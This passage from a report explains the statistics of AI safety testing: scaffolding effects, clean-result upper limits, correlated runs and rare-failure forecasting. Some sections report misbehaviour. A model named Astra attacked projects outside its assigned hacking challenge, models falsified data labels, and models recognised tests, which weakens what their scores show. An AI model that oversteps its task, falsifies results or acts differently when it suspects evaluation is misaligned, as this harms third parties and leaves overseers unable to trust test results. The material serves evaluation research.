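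A score can also miss part of the property. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders check 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for eight aspects of how a model works with its users. None of the 16 measured whether the model helps users check its answers, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how it works. Drawing on real conversations didn't guarantee wider coverage. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, covered four of the eight aspects to some degree, but a benchmark built by filtering its prompts covered only one. The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the eight aspects come mostly from research on human–computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that another list would give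 different results. The audit also didn't examine how models behave, so the gaps it found in the evidence don't show that models do badly on those aspects.

### The same model in different software

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue more broadly that testing a model alone can't establish how a product built on it will behave. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the *scaffold* (the prompts, tools, memory and other software around it) and C is the context of use. For example, two clinics using the same model would get different behaviour if one passed doctors' questions straight to it and the other made it ask about medications and allergies before recommending anything.

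They also ran a small experiment with 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, the maximum on their scale, but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. Model tests can still be useful under the formula, and how much they miss depends on how much S and C matter in practice.

David Gringras measured the effect of S in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He gave the February 2026 versions of six leading models the same questions from four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the first, the model reasoned in a loop with simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the draft answer. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined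 the results. The analysis covered 60,112 responses.

Before collecting the data, Gringras registered an equivalence margin of two percentage points. He would count a scaffold as equivalent to direct questioning only if the whole 90% interval for the change in the rate of safe answers lay between −2 and +2. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a small study can miss a real one.

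| Scaffold | Change in safe answers, all models together (points) | Range across the six models (points) | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with tools | −0.8 | −2.8 to +2.4 | Yes |
| Critic | −0.8 | −3.9 to +3.8 | Yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −15.5 to +0.9 | No |

The loop and the critic passed because their effects, though statistically significant, were small. But a developer releases one particular model, and a result pooled across models can be badly misleading about it. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the pooled score by only 0.4 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better.

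Part of the drop in scores under map-reduce came from the test itself. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the model calls that worked on the separate parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras put the options back for five models on 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. Four of the models recovered between 40% and 91% of the drop, and Llama 4 recovered none of it.

This led him to test the question format directly by having five models answer 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. The format also changed which model looked best. On sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% in multiple-choice form, but in open-ended form GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 75.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a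 language model graded the open-ended ones, so grader error may explain some of the gap.

The study has other limits. It didn't cover sabotage or weapons, where a wrong score would matter most. Gringras also built his test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, although map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when he left that model out.

The result means that a model can meet a release threshold when tested directly but miss it inside the product, or the reverse. The simplest remedy is to test the candidate model in the scaffold it will ship with. To rely on direct tests instead, the developer needs to show that the two conditions give equivalent failure rates for that model and scaffold. With a failure rate of around 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this takes roughly 2,000 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if there is truly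 no difference. The margin also has to suit the threshold. Two percentage points would be far too wide for a rule that blocks release at a 0.1% failure rate, because the rate could rise from 0.05% to 1% and still count as equivalent.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can detect that it is being tested even when the test copies the product's software exactly. This is called *evaluation awareness*.

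For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs, in fresh sessions, and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It recognised 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each of six groups of traditional tests, which ranged from attempts to catch it scheming to maths problems. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. The researchers had made the simulated conversations by replaying the opening of a real past conversation and letting the model write the next reply. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of its mistakes on real conversations seemed to involve users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

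These figures show what GPT-5.2 can detect when asked, not what it notices unprompted. In the scheming tests, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Its reasoning never mentioned this in the four groups of capability tests, although the model could identify nearly all of those runs as tests when asked. Neither measure shows whether noticing a test changes what the model does.

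A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects a grader, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, so the score can err in either direction. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges and found that it sometimes attacked open-source projects outside its assignment. It did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

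Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had the opposite problem, with results that looked good but were weak evidence of alignment. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had only three days for testing. In a statement that OpenAI published, it concluded that, given this awareness and the short time, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

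Apollo's conclusion is right about alignment in general, but the awareness Astra voiced can't easily explain the improvement on this one task. Suppose Astra had voiced awareness in 95% of the 10,000 runs and behaved well in all of those only because of it. The other 500 runs would then contain all 17 failures, a rate of 3.4%, which is still about a tenth of Sol's. Unvoiced awareness could explain more of the improvement. The news site Transformer notes that Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so Astra may have been aware more often than measured.

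OpenAI made a similar check on its own simulation. When it kept only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the simulation was less convincing to Astra than the GPT-5.2 figures might suggest. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on another test, in which a judge model compared a real record with a simulated one and picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, against the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

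OpenAI suggests that release decisions treat tests in which a model reasons about its graders much like tests it saw during training. A failure rate from such a test describes how the model behaves when it recognises a test, so the release rule shouldn't apply it to ordinary use without further evidence. The most direct evidence would come from running the same tasks with and without the cues that reveal the model is being tested, and showing that the failure rates are equivalent within a margin that suits the threshold. Santos-Grueiro's limit still applies, because the model may rely on a cue the tester missed.

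## Working out how much a clean result shows

Suppose a developer gives a model 520 harmful requests, and a reliable grader finds that the model refused all of them. This is a *clean result*, a test with no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the model could still fail on other requests. How high the true failure rate could be depends on the number of requests tested, and this limit can be calculated exactly if the trials are independent.

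### The upper limit after no failures

The probability that a model gets through n independent requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability of failing each one. A model that fails 1% of the time would get through 520 requests without a failure in only about 0.5% of tests, compared with 59% for a model that fails 0.1% of the time. The clean result therefore makes a failure rate of 1% implausible but is consistent with a rate of 0.1%.

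By convention, the dividing line is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 520 clean requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. If real uses were like the test requests, this limit would still allow about 5,700 failures per million uses.

The limit is roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This "rule of three" gives 0.58% for 520 requests. Rare failures take many trials to rule out, since a limit of one failure per million uses requires about three million clean trials.

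The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, regulatory guidance also calls for the rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in trials.

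*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The standard dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The upper limit on the new dye's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the standard dye. Even if the two dyes were equally risky, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

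Researchers can easily mistake the effect of a small sample for a discovery. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models reacted when researchers made tools fail at random. At the three lowest failure rates, no tool failed in any of 90 sets of trials. This looked just like the collapse in model behaviour that the researchers had predicted. But each set had at most 50 trials and a failure rate of 0.1% or less, so at least 95% of sets would be expected to have no failures by chance.

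The error bar that most AI researchers use has zero width when a test finds no failures. It is the observed failure rate, p̂, plus or minus about two standard errors. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of trials, so it is zero when p̂ is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that researchers shouldn't use this formula with fewer than a few hundred data points.

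*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, handles a clean result better. The researchers checked 20 components for false alarms and found none. They then reported an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate and compared it with the 20% tolerance they had set beforehand. The limit is weak, but readers can see exactly what the test supports.

### When the test finds a few failures

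The same reasoning works for any number of failures. Clopper and Pearson published the exact interval in 1934. If a test finds k failures, the interval's upper end is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's narrower interval, or a Bayesian one, because the exact interval is wider than it needs to be. For a release decision, an interval that is too wide is usually a smaller problem than one that is too narrow.

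With no failures, the upper end of the two-sided interval is slightly higher than the limit above, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side rather than 5%. After 520 clean requests it is 0.71% instead of 0.57%, so a developer should state which it used.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur points out that the model had answered each prompt five times, so the interval applies to the share of prompts that went wrong. Users are exposed to individual responses, and the card didn't give enough detail to work out how often those were harmful. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact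 numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

### Why the limit is not an estimate

The 1.8% is an upper limit on the new dye's risk, not an estimate of it. To get an estimate, Winkler and colleagues combine the data with prior knowledge. Suppose radiologists expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate would be 0.022% and their 95% limit 0.11%, a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the rule of three.

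The lower limit is only as reliable as the prior. An AI developer could get a reassuring limit from very few tests by assuming that its new model resembles a safe predecessor, but the release test is supposed to check that assumption. Using a supposedly neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, since Winkler and colleagues show that different ones put the limit for the dye anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

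They also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious stand-in for the true value. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disease, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the disease look less likely.

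The same thing can happen when a developer corrects for grader error. For example, a grader might raise no false alarms on 1,000 honest reports, catch 80% of false ones and flag 0.5% of a model's reports. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of zero, the corrected failure rate is 0.63%. Using the upper limit of 0.3% instead lowers the corrected rate to 0.25%, which makes the model look safer.

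### How far a clean result should shift the odds

A release decision also depends on how strongly the result favours an acceptable model over an unacceptable one. Kaur measures this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the model is unacceptable divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Let p_u be the failure rate of an unacceptable model, and let an acceptable model fail at r times that rate. For a clean result in n independent trials, the ratio is

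Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur sets r at 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If an unacceptable model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts gives Λ = 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would then put the chance of an unacceptable model at 44%, barely below the original 50%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result would lower that chance to 7%.

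Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given budget. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the most reassuring one possible, so it sets the ceiling on reassurance. Relabelling or regrouping the same results can't raise that ceiling.

To find out how many trials a test needs, choose the value τ that Λ has to reach and solve for n:

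n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)] ≈ −ln τ / [p_u(1 − r)]

A τ of 0.5 halves the odds and a τ of 0.1 divides them by ten. The right value depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The table shows how many clean trials each standard requires when r is 0.5. Its second row uses a different standard, under which an unacceptable model must have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result.

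| Standard | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unacceptable model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds divided by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds divided by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to meet the first three standards at a rate of 1%, but too small to meet any of them at 0.1%.

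These figures show how strong the evidence from a clean result is, but not how likely a model is to get one. If a release rule required a clean result on 458 prompts, an acceptable model that fails 0.5% of the time would pass only about 10% of the time. A bigger test that allows some failures is fairer. With 2,000 prompts and up to 12 failures allowed, the same model would pass about 79% of the time, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass about 4% of the time.

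### Where clean results stop being informative

Nobody can run an unlimited number of trials. If N is the largest feasible number, the formula can be turned round to give the lowest unacceptable rate for which a clean result can meet the standard:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

Kaur states two theorems about this boundary. Above p_min, some feasible number of trials is enough for a clean result to shift the odds by the required factor, but below it no feasible number is, however varied the prompts. Both theorems hold because Λ shrinks as n grows, so a tester can't do better than to use all N trials. With 100,000 trials, r at 0.5 and the modest aim of halving the odds, p_min is about 1.4 failures in 100,000.

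The rate in the formula is p_u, which the developer chooses by deciding what is unacceptable. It differs from p, which Kaur presents as the rate at which a type of harm occurs and which nobody knows before the test. Because the developer chooses p_u, the boundary is best read as a limit on how strict a threshold clean results can support. For a catastrophic harm, one failure in 100,000 uses may be far too many. Kaur recommends that developers admit when a clean result can't certify a category and name the other evidence they rely on, which might include extrapolation from more common failures.

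The scoring rule can change whether a category of failure is practical to test. A grader that also counts borderline answers will record more failures from the same model, and higher failure rates take fewer trials to rule out. The developer then has to show that borderline answers are a good predictor of serious ones.

### One failure compared with none

Suppose the 520 prompts produce one failure. The likelihood ratio becomes

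Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − r·p_u)]ⁿ⁻¹

If an unacceptable model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%, the likelihood ratio for one failure is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds that the model is unacceptable by about half. A clean result would be weaker evidence, lowering those odds by about a quarter.

At higher rates the order reverses. The two results carry equal weight at the *crossing rate*, which is approximately

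p× ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r at 0.5, the crossing rate is 0.13%. When the unacceptable rate is above that, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, because an unacceptable model would probably have failed at least once. When the unacceptable rate is twice the crossing rate, a single failure is no evidence either way, and beyond that it favours the acceptable model. For example, a single failure in 520 prompts is more likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time, which would fail two or three times on average, than from one that fails 1% of the time, which would fail about five times.

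The crossing rate falls as the test grows, to about 7 in a million for 100,000 trials. This rate applies only to questions about how often a model fails. If the question is whether a model can produce a dangerous output at all, one reproducible example is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, and even a long test without one is weak evidence that it can't.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep an unacceptable model's chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have at least that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

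Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference. For a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, power was 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 prompts, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with the largest suite, SafetyBench. Reaching 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. A developer that ran AdvBench on an old and a new model would miss this drop more than three times out of four.

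Kaur assumed the failure rates, so the audit assesses only sample sizes. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a model should not refuse, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. These details affect the exact percentages, but not the conclusion that the suites are big enough to detect common failures and far too small to detect rare ones.

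A clean result also sets an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers write. But without evidence that links the test requests to real ones, the 0.57% limit can't be applied to requests from ordinary users or attackers.

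### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Testers who attack a model usually report the share of attempts that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that such figures often can't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the comparisons mix different things or rest on poor measurements. Kaur's formula adds another reason. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack works on an unacceptable model and q₀ the probability that it works on an acceptable one. If n independent attacks all fail, then

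Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If an attack works on 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the attack instead works on 90% of unacceptable models and 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it mostly extracts harmless material that the grader flags anyway, five failures in a row cut the odds by a factor of only 7.6. If it worked equally well on both, its failure wouldn't change the odds.

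These percentages are illustrations, and the real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate q₁, testers need a model they know is unacceptable, such as one with its safeguards removed. Kaur found that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. To estimate q₀, testers need a model they have good reason to consider acceptable. Evaluation awareness also makes q₁ unreliable, because a candidate model that recognises the test may resist an attack that worked on the reference model.

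Testers must also count trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh random seed. Kaur leaves open whether such adaptive attacks could find rare failures with far fewer trials than the theorems imply, and accepts that demonstrating this would move the boundary.

### Repeated runs are not independent trials

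The limits above assume independent trials, but the trials in many tests aren't independent, because the designers write prompts from a few templates or run each prompt several times. A model that has refused a request once will probably refuse it again, so the second refusal adds little information.

The standard correction is the *effective sample size*. If n responses come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group, then

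n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a test runs each of 100 prompts 10 times, and the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, the 1,000 responses are equivalent to 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, independent trials. If all 1,000 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.6%, instead of the 0.3% for 1,000 independent trials.

Kaur says that putting n_eff into the formula for the limit gives only a rough guide, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. One option is the beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For this example, it puts the limit at about 1.0%. That figure depends on the assumed distribution, but a developer can avoid the assumption by counting prompts instead of responses. If none of 100 independent prompts failed in ten runs each, the limit is 3.0%.

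A correlation of 0.5 may be too low. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, and on average 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. Treating every run as independent made the error bars about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct error bars by at most 23%.

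*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found similar correlations when models rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If the correlation between repeats is ρ, repeating a prompt can't give more information than 1/ρ independent trials, which is two when ρ is 0.5. Neither study measured safety failures, so a developer shouldn't assume their figures apply to safety tests.

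The developer can't estimate the correlation from a clean result, because there is no variation to analyse when every response passes. They need a value from a similar test that produced failures, preferably on a closely related model.

The choice of unit can change the upper limit a great deal. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* bases its verdict on 20 components, which gives a limit of 13.9%. Counting each component separately in each condition tested gives no false alarms in 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%, which the paper treats as descriptive. Using the higher limit for the verdict was right, because the same component under different conditions is hardly a new trial.

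### Running the same prompts a hundred times

Repeating prompts is still useful for finding those that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small models, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. Some of the changes came from the grader rather than the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the overall verdict on the prompt 92.5% of the time.

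Attackers can retry a prompt that fails. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time will usually fail in all three of three test runs, but an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested fewer prompts but ran each one more times. The study used 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five for each of 18 types of risk. At temperature zero, four models answered each prompt three times, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. Every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the longer test, as expected, because more runs give each prompt more chances to fail.

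Broadwater's main example compares Gemma 3N E4B with GPT-OSS 20B. In the short test their safety scores were almost equal, at 0.978 and 0.989. In the long test their failure rates were far apart, and the size of the gap depended on what counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Also answers without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
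| Also incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% |

The study's own numbers don't support Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing hid the difference. The benchmark gives one point for a safe answer, half a point for an answer without a clear refusal and nothing for the rest. Scoring the long test's answers this way gives averages of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Three runs of the same prompts should give roughly the same averages, because repetition makes an average more precise but doesn't raise or lower it. Chance could plausibly move a score based on 270 answers by about 0.03, but Gemma's benchmark score is 0.10 too high. Something else must have differed between the two tests, perhaps the scoring.

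The failure rates from the long test are still informative about these 90 prompts. Broadwater found that the rates stabilized after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, and used them to predict about 19,500 failures per 100,000 uses for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. These predictions assume that users send requests like the 90 prompts, which were chosen for their risk, so they are a poor guide to everyday use. With a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 responses per model provide only as much information about new prompts as about 178 independent trials, and ten runs of each prompt would already have provided as much as 164. A developer who wants a tighter limit on the overall failure rate should therefore use most of the runs on new prompts, with two or three runs of each to estimate the correlation.

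## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A plain test records only whether each response was a failure, so a thousand clean responses look the same whether the model was nowhere near failing or came close many times. Researchers have developed methods that use more information. One measures how likely each test prompt was to cause a failure and extrapolates from the riskiest prompts. Another predicts how many responses a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. A third searches a model's possible answers to a single prompt for harmful ones.

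### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Larsen found prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and more runs reveal many more of them. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

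Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, p, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a deployment much larger than the test. The method has five steps:

1. Draw test prompts at random from the same source as the prompts the model will receive after release.
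2. Measure p for each prompt.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The main assumption is that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. One of them produces this line. Jones and colleagues chose that pattern partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so this choice is an informed guess that has to be checked against data.

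The straight line is equivalent to a power law. If p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and that the riskiest one reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, or two thirds of its earlier value, and the forecast keeps multiplying by two thirds:

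| One prompt in | Failure probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

The formula gives the same answer. A line through the two measured points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52, so Q(100,000) is −1.41 and p is 1.7%. With one response per prompt, the test would almost certainly have shown no failures. But in a deployment of 100,000 prompts, the chance of at least one failure would be roughly 10%, because the small failure probabilities of many risky prompts add up.

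The forecast is very sensitive to the top few scores. If the riskiest test prompt had a failure probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18%, and with 10⁻⁵ it would be 0.03%. Fitting the line to ten points rather than two makes the forecast steadier, but ten points is still a small sample.

### How well the forecasts have held up

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to get the answer out of another model. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular sentence containing the answer. The researchers could calculate this from the probability the model assigns to each *token* (a word or piece of a word), which let them measure an extremely small p without sampling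 any responses.

Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Only 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

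The probability of one particular sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of harm, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times, and they counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. But a hundred answers per prompt are too few to measure a rate as low as one in a million.

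Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities more efficiently with a method called importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, then sample from that version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. It can also underestimate the probability of failure if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

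The same study gives the forecasting idea some support. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then used 30% of the results to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the held-out set was only a little more than twice as large as the set used to make them, and both contained rewordings of the same requests.

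In a harder test, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The paper measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, using eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

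This doesn't invalidate the earlier result. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted each of these forecasts to only 44 prompts, compared with 900 for the 86% figure, and the factors come from the deployment size that was worst for each model. With 5,000 prompts from the same collection and five other scores, such as text length or toxicity, the average forecast was too high for four and too low for one. A developer therefore can't assume that the method errs on the safe side, or correct it with a safety margin taken from a different property.

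Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. Chance variation in the ten highest scores makes the forecast too high on average, even when the true tail is perfectly straight. If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. The most dangerous cause is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If a share ε of all prompts belongs to this kind, the probability that none of the m test prompts does but at least one of the N deployment prompts does is

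(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ]

If ε is one in 10,000, the test has 1,000 prompts and the deployment has 100,000, this probability is 90%. In the worked example, if such prompts succeeded half the time, the forecast of 1.7% would be too low by a factor of about 30. A better line wouldn't correct the forecast, because the ten scores contain no information about these prompts.

They propose fine-tuning the model until its risk scores follow the line more closely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets of toxic prompts. An earlier version also improved the forecasts, but the models it was checked on then answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. A developer who tries this therefore also has to test whether the model still responds normally to ordinary prompts.

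### Predicting when the first failure will come

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study T, the number of responses a model gives to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each has the same probability p of being unsafe, T averages 1/p. A prompt that fails once in a thousand responses therefore takes an average of a thousand responses to produce an unsafe one.

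For most prompts, the tester runs out of budget before seeing a failure. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while many patients are still alive. They know only that each of those patients survived at least until the end of the trial. Statisticians call such incomplete records censored, and *survival analysis* is the set of statistical methods for using them. The record for a prompt with 500 safe responses is also censored, because it shows only that T is more than 500.

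The method works as follows:

1. Sample many responses to a set of training prompts, and train a predictor that estimates from a prompt's text how early its first failure is likely to come.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide, before sampling, how many responses to allow for each.
3. Sample the responses and estimate how often a failure came earlier than predicted. Because the budget leaves some prompts untested, those that were tested count for more.
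4. Choose the least cautious setting of the predictor at which early failures stay within an agreed share, such as 10%.

For a new prompt, the calibrated predictor then gives a lower bound, L, without sampling any responses. If L is 200, the claim is that the first unsafe response will be number 200 or later.

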